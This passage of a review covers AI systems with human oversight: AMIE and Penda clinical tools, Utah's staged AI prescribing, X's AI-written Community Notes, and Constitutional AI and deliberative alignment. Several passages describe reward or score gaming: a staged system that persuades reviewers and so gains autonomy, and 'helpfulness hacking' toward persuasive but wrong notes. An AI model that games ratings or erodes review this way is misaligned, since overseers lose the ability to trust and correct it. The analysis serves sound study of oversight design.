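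After the interview, the system writes a medical note with its proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician can compare the note with the full transcript and edit any part of it. The physician then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation, and remains responsible for the decision.

Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. They went through each case three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same restrictions as AMIE. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and another group rated the results.

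| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no personal medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, often after edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

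AMIE's cases ended with the best results, but the reviewers' edits improved the diagnostic part of its notes in only four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses three times as often. This fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, since a better draft has fewer errors for a reviewer to fix and more correct content that edits can damage.

Reviewers often shortened AMIE's notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its list of possible diagnoses, and this may have caused some of the damage. They also removed invented details and added advice to seek more urgent care, about equally often for all three groups. The raters were satisfied with the reviewer's decision in only half of AMIE's cases, and their usual objection was that the reviewer hadn't edited the note appropriately.

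Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the reviewer relies on AMIE's interview, which covered just 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important. A reviewer can't find a symptom in the transcript if nobody asked about it, and can request a follow-up only after noticing that the question is missing.

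Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians. The clinicians had to interview patients by text and withhold their opinions, which isn't how they normally work. The patients were also actors, so the study can't show what happens to sick people.

### The system checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, reverses the roles. The clinician examines the patient and makes the decisions, and a model looks for mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes an important part of it, such as the diagnosis or the prescription.

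The clinician then sees one of three colours. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the clinician can open. Red brings up a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave the decision unchanged. Clinicians would start clicking past red warnings if they saw too many, so Penda adjusted the instructions until only serious problems triggered one. Missing vital signs trigger a red warning, but most gaps in the patient's history don't.

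In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda gave the decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the tool ran in the background without showing its results. Independent physicians then rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it.

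Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that about 35% of visits had a diagnostic error without the tool and 29% with it, while about 55% had a treatment error without the tool and 48% with it.

The warnings did little by themselves. In the first month, clinicians who could see them left almost as many serious problems unresolved as those who couldn't, even though Penda judged most of the warnings to be sound. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed each of them how they compared with their peers. After that, the clinicians acted on more of the warnings. The share of their visits that initially drew a red warning also fell from 45% to 35% over the study, apparently because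 they had learned to avoid some of the mistakes.

OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it, which is a reason for caution. The raters also saw only the written records, so a clinician who took better notes could appear to give better care. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits in place of the physicians, it found a larger benefit, including 22% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

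A larger trial of the tool's effect on patients' health followed. In Agweyu and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics treated 9,691 patients with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. According to ReachMD, it occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, not a significant difference. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians with the tool nevertheless wrote better notes and made better decisions.

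The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If half the patients had gone without the tool, a 2% failure rate would mean about 97 failures in that group. A 15% reduction would prevent about 15 of them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

Rare catches can still matter a great deal to the patients. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician, Njeri, who said the tool helped her spot a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. A case like this would hardly affect the trial's average, and it might not count at all if the harm would have appeared after the 14 days.

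Penda's clinicians usually form an opinion before they see the model's output, whereas AMIE's reviewers start from a finished proposal. Forming an opinion first may protect clinicians from automation bias, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

### Loosening the review in stages

Operators may want to review a system less if it seems reliable. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reported on a Nolla Health app that prescribes acne treatments. "Approves" is a little strong, since the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and expressly does not endorse the company's use of AI. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

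The app treats adults and can choose only from approved courses of treatment, using photographs of the face and answers to set questions. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
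2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them daily.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions has a similar design. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

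If the app makes a serious error at rate q, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% when q = 3% and n = 100. So finding no serious errors in 100 prescriptions would be reasonable evidence that the rate is below 3%, and finding none in 500 would lower the limit to about 0.6%. These limits assume that the physician notices every serious error. If the physician notices only half of them, the limits are about twice as high.

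Automation bias therefore affects both individual prescriptions and the evidence for loosening the review. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That figure is stronger evidence if the clinicians chose a treatment before seeing the recommendation.

A weekly sample is a much weaker check. Suppose one prescription in 200 is harmful and a physician reads 20 a week. Each week's sample would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of containing a harmful one, so on average the physician would wait more than two months to see the first. That delay is easier to accept for acne creams than for most drugs. The legal position is also uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app counts as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

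Utah's stages depend mainly on the number of patients. In an October 2026 study, Mazzoni and Failla instead base a system's independence on how often it agrees with people. At first, their system makes its own decision on each case but doesn't show it to the person in charge. If the two agree often enough, the system starts to challenge the person's decisions, using similar past cases as evidence. If they agree even more often, it decides alone and requests help only when it lacks evidence.

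The score that controls these changes gives more weight to recent cases:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{v} \lambda^{\,v-k}\,\delta_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{v} \lambda^{\,v-k}}$$

Here v is the number of comparisons so far, and δ is 1 if the system and the person agreed in comparison k and 0 if they didn't. The number λ sets how quickly old comparisons lose weight. With λ at 0.9 and agreement in three of four comparisons, the score is 0.71 if the disagreement came last and 0.79 if it came first. If the score falls far enough, the system goes back to observing.

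Mazzoni and Failla compared this with a system that retrieves past cases and defers when unsure, but has no such stages. When 40% of the relevant knowledge changed during the test, the staged system made fewer errors in every version they tried. When only 10% changed, it did about as well as the simpler system, as long as it didn't discount older cases.

The people in these tests were simulated, so the tests leave out the main danger, which is that a real reviewer may trust the system too readily. The score compares the system's answer with the person's final decision, including any change of mind after a challenge. If the system talks someone out of a correct decision, the case counts as agreement, so an overly trusting reviewer would help the system reach the point of deciding alone sooner. After that, its answers no longer affect the score unless someone flags a mistake, so the score can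 stay high while the system gets worse. Mazzoni and Failla therefore call for periodic human review for as long as the score is used to justify letting the system act alone.

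## How do systems with all three parts perform?

On X, formerly Twitter, AI systems now write fact-checking notes from search results, and volunteers decide which ones the public sees. The volunteers rate these notes about as highly as notes written by people, or slightly higher. But the ratings measure how helpful a note seems, and the main studies didn't check whether the notes were accurate.

X launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with sources. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In September 2025, X admitted the first AI writers. It labels their notes as AI-written and puts them through the same rating process.

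### Scoring by agreement across viewpoints

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the equation at the core of the scoring:

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here r is the predicted rating of note n by user u, with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The number μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u, and f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, accounts for whatever the other terms don't explain. The software estimates all these numbers together from past ratings. It has no data on the raters' politics, but f_u is usually negative for people on the left and positive for people on the right.

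Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and f_u is −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Note A gets a "helpful" rating from 70% of raters on each side and "not helpful" from the rest. Note B gets "helpful" from all 90 of its left-wing raters but only one of its ten right-wing raters. For note A, 0.3 + i_n = 0.7, so its score is 0.40. For note B, the equation has to give 1.0 on the left and 0.1 on the right:

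$$0.3 + i_n - f_n = 1.0, \qquad 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0.1$$

Adding the two gives i_n = 0.25. Note B has the higher average rating, 0.91 against 0.70, but note A has the higher score.

The software also pulls every note's score towards zero, which mainly affects notes with few ratings. In a simplified version, if n ratings average d above what the rest of the equation predicts, the score is nd/(n + λ), where λ is the strength of the pull. With d = 0.5 and λ = 5, a note with five ratings scores 0.25 and one with 50 ratings scores 0.45.

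Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note generally needs at least ten ratings before X can show it and at least five before X can reject it. All other notes stay in "needs more ratings".

Both sides can approve a wrong note if they share a mistaken belief. Some evidence suggests this is rare. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But people wrote those notes, on a subject with plenty of authoritative sources, so the figure may not hold for AI-written notes on breaking news.

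### From a flagged post to a rated note

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It works in five steps:

1. **Search.** X supplies a post that enough users have flagged as potentially misleading. The model Grok 4 Fast searches the web and X for evidence, and its prompt asks for sources from the left, centre and right. It also reads the replies and looks up the author, partly to find out whether the post is a joke.
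2. **Decision.** A second model, GPT-5 mini, decides whether the post needs a note and whether the evidence is strong enough to support one. Its instructions favour abstaining when in doubt.
3. **Drafting.** GPT-5 mini writes a note of fewer than 280 characters and cites at least one of the sources.
4. **Automatic checks.** Software checks the note's length and whether its links work. A small model from X predicts whether raters will think that the note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.
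5. **Human rating.** The note goes to the volunteers, who decide whether X shows it.

The system can discard a weak draft but doesn't rewrite it, so it has a checking step without a full self-refinement loop.

The system abstained on 29.0% of posts because they didn't seem to need a note and on 6.9% because it had too little evidence. Later events mostly supported these decisions, as X went on to show a human-written note on only 7.8% of the first group and 12.2% of the second. But the system lacked the tools to handle some posts. Among those it skipped for lack of evidence, people later wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts and 73% of the posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest adding reverse image search for posts about AI-generated content.

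### What raters thought of the notes

The AI system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on about half of the same posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 people. The table gives the average percentage of a note's ratings that were "helpful" or "not helpful".

| Raters | Helpful: AI notes | Helpful: human notes | Not helpful: AI notes | Not helpful: human notes |
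|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher, but the gap in helpful ratings was only about 6 points on the right, compared with 11 on the left and 13 among neutral raters. The results were similar when Li and Bakker used only posts that had both kinds of note.

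The AI notes' advantage shrinks when the same person rates both notes on a post. In 71.0% of these comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating. The AI note got the higher rating in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. Li and Bakker also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. The AI notes seem slightly more helpful on average, but the difference is probably smaller than the one in the table. The raters could also see which notes were AI-written, and the study can't show whether the label changed their ratings.

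Raters can attach tags to explain their ratings. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters tagged the AI notes as having good sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings, compared with 51.2% for the human notes. In unfavourable ratings, they tagged the AI notes as argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%) but as unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), frequently because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. They tagged the two kinds as incorrect about equally often (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes). The tags suggest that raters preferred the AI notes' tone and sources, but not that they found the facts more accurate.

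Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers, gave the AI notes' sources an average of 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for the human notes' sources. However, it had ratings for only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes. The comparison leaves out links to X, which people cited far more often than the AI did. Such links can matter because the original post can be the best evidence that someone has misquoted it.

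The AI notes' advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find. On posts about AI-generated content, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why two studies seem to disagree

Although raters preferred the AI notes, X showed them less often than the human ones. Two months later, in June 2026, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, reported the opposite for the whole platform. It examined all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by 24 AI accounts. The "verdict success rate" in the last two rows is R Street's measure. For Li and Bakker's posts, the rate is calculated from their published figures.

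| Result | Li and Bakker's posts | Whole platform |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes shown | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Human notes shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| AI notes rejected | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Human notes rejected | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Verdict success rate, AI | 92.1% | 88.8% |
| Verdict success rate, human | 81.4% | 68.5% |

The largest difference is in how often X showed human notes, and the choice of posts probably explains much of it. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts that enough users had flagged and that their AI system had also written about. Across the platform, people also write notes on posts that hardly anyone sees, and these notes may never get ten ratings. In R Street Institute's data, 17.6% of human notes were on posts that the note's writer didn't consider misleading, and X doesn't let AI systems write such notes.

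The AI writers differed too. Li and Bakker tested one system, while the platform figure combines 24 accounts, a few of which wrote most of the notes. X also lets more successful AI writers submit more notes. Under the rules that Miller and colleagues describe, an account's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that X shows minus the share it rejects. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500, so weak AI writers don't affect the average much.

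Timing explains why X showed fewer AI notes than human notes on the posts Li and Bakker studied. An AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged a post, but a person can write at once. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The human notes received a median of 51 ratings and the AI notes 22, and having few ratings lowers a note's score.

When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other, X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the shares were 27.9% and 27.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison by time included only 190 AI notes, so it could have missed a gap of several points. Still, AI and human notes seem to do about equally well when they appear on the same posts at about the same time. The twofold advantage across the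 platform is probably due mainly to which posts and writers the figures include.

### Does the verdict success rate measure quality?

R Street Institute wanted to separate the quality of notes from the shortage of raters, so its measure ignores every note without a verdict:

$$\text{verdict success rate} = \frac{\text{notes shown}}{\text{notes shown} + \text{notes rejected}}$$

On Li and Bakker's posts, this gives 13.07/(13.07 + 1.12), or 92.1%, for the AI notes and 18.02/(18.02 + 4.13), or 81.4%, for the human ones. The AI notes score higher even though X showed them less often, because it rarely rejected them. Avoiding rejection is a strength, and X also rejected fewer of the AI notes when the comparison was limited to notes written within an hour of each other (2.1%, against 6.0% of the human ones).

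But the measure leaves out about 80% of the AI notes and 87% of the human notes in R Street's data, and those notes may be worse than the ones it counts. In June 2026, nearly half of the notes without a verdict had ten or more ratings, so raters had considered many of them without agreeing enough to reach a verdict.

R Street nevertheless assumes that notes awaiting ratings are as good as those with verdicts. It estimates that if raters reviewed 7,040 neglected AI notes, X would show about 6,193 of them, or 88%. On Li and Bakker's posts, X showed only 28% of the AI notes that had at least 30 ratings. That figure is probably too low for the notes R Street counted, because R Street had already excluded notes that X blocks for drawing support from only one side, but 88% looks much too high.

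A writer can also raise its verdict success rate by deleting notes. Suppose X would show 18 of a writer's notes and reject ten. The rate is 18/28, or 64%. If the writer deletes eight of the ten before X rejects them, the rate rises to 18/20, or 90%, although X shows the same notes. X's own AI writer now deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, so the rate would be a poor way to compare it with human writers.

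R Street also measured how much work the notes create for volunteers. Across the platform, AI notes received 304 ratings for each note that X showed, compared with 908 for human notes. On Li and Bakker's posts, the figures work out at about 455 and 610, so AI notes still needed fewer ratings, but by about a quarter rather than two thirds.

### A few accounts, and then mostly X

Within a year, AI accounts were writing a large share of the notes in X's Community Notes programme. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported in November 2025 that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor. An early analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write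 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

Indicator described a programme dominated by a few hobbyists and researchers, but X itself soon turned out to be the main writer. Miller and colleagues report that X's Community Writer, which uses several accounts, wrote 52% of the notes that X showed in June. In October, DiResta reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs all six AI writers that dominate the programme.

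This concentration makes a shared mistake more serious, because one family of models could repeat it across thousands of posts. The scoring should catch a note that favours one side, but it is less likely to catch an error that people on both sides would miss. X's AI writer also covers posts for which people proposed no notes. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had only AI-written proposals and 30% had only human-written ones.

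The Community Writer is more elaborate than Li and Bakker's system. A small model first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a visible note. Two versions of Grok, a general model and CN Grok, which X has trained on Community Notes data, then search for evidence and write up to three drafts each. Other models discard drafts that they predict raters will dislike, that repeat the faults of recently rejected notes, or whose sources don't match the images in the post.

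If a note hasn't succeeded after one hour or three hours, the system also researches and writes a new version, which it submits only if it differs meaningfully from the first. In June, it submitted revised notes on 1,363 posts, and X showed one on 78 of them (5.7%). First attempts succeeded on between 7.9% and 10.5% of posts, depending on how many users had flagged them, and produced about 3,500 visible notes, so revision added little to the total. The lower success rate doesn't mean that revision made notes worse, because the system revises only notes that haven't already succeeded.

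### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X introduced a system that involves more revision. When an experienced contributor requests a note, Grok drafts one, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, the system then evaluates whether a new version would be "a meaningful improvement". This design has all three parts, since the model looks for sources, people criticise the draft, and the model rewrites it.

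De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, collected every version of these notes up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They used GPT-5.5 to sort the suggestions by type. About 40% challenged a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Nearly half of the suggestions had no link and made no checkable claim.

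The system acted on 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of suggestions about wording, but only 1.2% of suggestions that expressed personal values. Some contributors used the suggestion box to object to AI-written notes altogether, and only 4% of these comments changed the text.

Final versions had significantly higher helpfulness scores than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more, though individual notes often got worse before they got better. Some of the average gain may have come from chance, because the system replaces badly rated notes more readily, and an unusually low first score tends to be followed by a higher one. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so part of the improvement could also reflect different raters.

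To find which kinds of feedback helped most, De and colleagues examined 285 revisions in which the system had adopted at least one suggestion. Feedback that challenged a claim was associated with a larger gain, as was feedback from people who rated many notes. Feedback from people with strongly partisan rating histories was associated with a smaller gain. Suggestions that included a link or that people could otherwise verify did no better than the rest. The sample is small, but this last result is further reason not to treat a higher helpfulness score as evidence of greater accuracy.

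Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. If the 1.8% counts every version separately, X showed a Collaborative Note on at most about 3% of the posts that had one. The main obstacle seems to be a lack of raters. Collaborative Notes had a median of five raters across all versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. X generally needs at least ten ratings to show a note, and each new version starts with none.

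The low success rate doesn't show that human suggestions are useless, because 76.5% of the posts had no other note and so may have been harder to check or less widely seen. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from earlier versions, using people who rated both versions to estimate how far opinion has shifted.

### Training on community ratings

Feedback from Community Notes can also change the model itself. In June 2025, Li and colleagues, a team that includes X staff, proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback. The reward model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate a note. The system puts these predictions into the scoring equation and uses the resulting i_n as the reward.

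In the earlier example, a draft with note A's ratings would get a reward of 0.40 and one with note B's ratings 0.25, even though note B has the higher average. Training on this reward would discourage notes that appeal to only one side, whereas ordinary human feedback can reward sycophancy. But if raters on both sides believed that ibuprofen was safe until week 30 of pregnancy, a note repeating that old limit could still get a high reward.

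Li and colleagues warn of a related risk, "helpfulness hacking". A model that learns to maximise ratings could write neutral, persuasive notes that are wrong, and a more capable model could find apparent evidence for almost any claim. Like the WebGPT and GopherCite teams, they suggest having two models debate each note to help raters judge it. They also expect a simple version of the reward to produce bland notes that sound alike, so they propose an extra reward for trying new styles and approaches.

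AI writers could also overload the raters. *Needs More Ratings* cites research that found that, before X admitted AI writers, 91% of posts with a proposed note never got a visible one. In June 2026, 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. X uses quotas and automatic deletions to limit the problem. The Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and received 22% of ratings. Li and colleagues suggest reusing approved notes on similar posts, but a note placed on the wrong post could damage trust.

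People may also stop contributing if AI systems write most of the notes. R Street Institute found no sign of this up to March 2026, when people were still writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. But that was before AI systems wrote half of the visible notes. Losing human writers could eventually mean losing raters too.

X has put part of the proposal into practice by training CN Grok on notes that people found helpful, although Miller and colleagues don't say whether this training uses the proposed reward. Several other parts of the Community Writer also predict ratings, to help choose posts, pick the best draft, discard weak drafts and delete struggling notes. If raters consistently overlook some kind of error, notes containing it could pass all these stages. Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings and views, so their results can't show whether this happens.

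### Reusing feedback without retraining

The Intel system instead stores people's corrections and retrieves them for similar questions. A model first sorts each comment into factual corrections and advice about style. The system later adds the corrections to the retrieved documents and the advice to the model's instructions. The Community Writer similarly shows a model its 100 most recent successful notes and 100 failed ones, so that the model can reject drafts with the same faults.

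Pelc and colleagues tested the system on 80 reworded questions from Intel's technical support, using a year of comments from people who had disliked an answer. The system found relevant feedback for 76 of the questions but used it in only 61% of its answers. In one case, a user had pointed out that a manufacturer used only models a and b of a product. The system retrieved this correction but still listed a, b and c in its answer.

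A Community Note needs support from people with different viewpoints, while one Intel user can supply a correction that affects everyone who asks a similar question. A model merges conflicting comments, and the system gives every comment it retrieves equal weight, regardless of the user's expertise or the comment's age. This approach may suit technical questions with one right answer, but a mistaken correction could spread quickly.

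The evidence for the Intel system is also much weaker. A model judged its answers, whereas tens of thousands of volunteers rated Li and Bakker's notes. On another test, with 68 questions about fictional dialogues, the average grade rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5. However, the team had removed 30% of the background text and created the feedback from answers based on the full text, so the feedback could supply the missing facts. Pelc and colleagues describe this test mainly as a check that the system works as intended.

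### Which part makes the difference?

None of these studies removed search, revision and human feedback one at a time. Pelc and colleagues compared answers with and without stored feedback, but search was always on. Li and Bakker tested only one complete system. De and colleagues compared successive versions of the same notes, but had no group of similar notes left unrevised. Miller and colleagues measured how well two of the Community Writer's parts make predictions, but didn't run the writer with either part switched off. OpenScholar's ablations come closer, but people gave that system no feedback while it was answering.

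X could run the missing experiment by comparing notes from the full system with notes written without search, without the automatic checks or without training on community ratings. Its Community Writer may already submit a second note from the general version of Grok alongside the one from CN Grok on a random 10% of posts, and X could use the same arrangement for this comparison. Experts who didn't know which system had written each note would have to check the notes' accuracy, because the volunteers' ratings don't measure it.

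## Can the same methods make answers follow social norms?

The same methods can make answers follow social norms to some extent. A model can compare its draft with a written rule much as it compares a draft with a source, and training based on such comparisons has reduced harmful answers. But retrieval often makes models more willing to answer harmful questions, sometimes even when the retrieved documents are harmless.

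An answer can be correct and well cited but still clash with local norms. Suppose someone planning a work trip to a region where most people consider drinking unacceptable asks an assistant where to take the team on Thursday evening. The assistant searches a city guide and recommends a bar that is five minutes from the hotel and open until midnight. Both facts are true and the guide supports them, so the answer would get full marks for correctness and citations. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example.

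Nothing in the guide would reveal the fault, so the checker needs something else to compare the answer with, such as a written principle, a company's policy, a record of similar cases or a survey of local values. These take the place of the source but leave more room for disagreement. Two people who read the leaflet on ibuprofen will agree that it gives week 30 as the limit, but they may disagree about whether recommending a bar is disrespectful and about who gets to decide.

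### Critique and revision against written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses self-refinement to produce training data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm for the revision stage, and another 16 for comparing answers. The method has five steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to draw out harmful content. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
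2. A prompt based on a randomly chosen principle asks the model to criticise its answer. It responded that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer, in this case to advise against the idea. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat with other principles, for four revisions in all.
4. A model fresh from pretraining learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
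5. The resulting model writes pairs of answers to harmful requests, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as in RLHF.

Constitutional AI replaced only part of the human feedback. Models supplied all 182,831 comparisons about harm, but people supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than equally helpful models trained by ordinary RLHF. It also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The comparison somewhat favoured the final model, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless. The older ratings used to train the RLHF models had rewarded evasion.

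Unaided revision seems to work better here than on maths. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well without them, when the prompt just asked for a rewrite.

Too much reinforcement learning made the model scold users or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Overconfident comparisons contributed to this. When the comparing model reasoned before choosing, it was usually almost certain of its choice, so Bai and colleagues limited its stated probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the reward formula for RLHF, a 99% preference implies a score difference of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. A 60% preference implies a difference of only about 0.4, so an extreme answer increases the reward much less.

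### A constitution drafted by the public

Bai and colleagues had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought that a wider group should refine them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The participants, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and location, could also add their own statements. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect, which left 275 statements.

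Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. It then scored each statement s by multiplying the chances that a random member of each group g would agree with it:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose one group has 800 people and the other 200. A statement supported by 98% of the large group and 60% of the small one has 90% support overall, but its score is 0.98 × 0.60, or 0.59. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included, although the first has more support overall. Like the scoring of Community Notes, this scoring method rewards agreement across groups.

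The team chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and not on the basis of a theory of fairness. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it banned bad behaviour.

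The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public version and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and maths (85.6% and 85.2%). The public version showed less bias in all nine categories of a social stereotype test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

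People who chatted with both models noticed little difference. The largest gap, in ratings of harm, corresponds to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels that scale inconsistently, so it is unclear which model won. None of the tests directly measured how well either model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict.

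### Teaching a model the policy

Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce training examples but doesn't teach the model the text of those principles. OpenAI trained o1 and related reasoning models with a method that does, described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024).

Developers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. They put the relevant part of the safety policy in the prompt, and the model reasons about a request and answers it. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts but keep the reasoning that refers to it, and train the model on the result. To reproduce that reasoning, the model has to recall the policy. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model then improves its reasoning.

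In one example, a user asked o1 for an untraceable payment method for an adult website so that the police couldn't find them. o1 refused. According to its reasoning, running such a site might be legal, but hiding from the police brought the request under the rule against helping with wrongdoing. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out that a benchmark score of about 95% still leaves some failures on ordinary chat requests.

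Other developers soon built on the idea. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SafeChain and STAR-1, two training collections that pair harmful requests with detailed reasoning and clear refusals. In April 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang reported a broader test in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, using seven reasoning models as teachers for six other models. Larger teachers didn't consistently produce safer students, and training with a very small teacher cut a 14-billion-parameter student's scores on general tests by about half.

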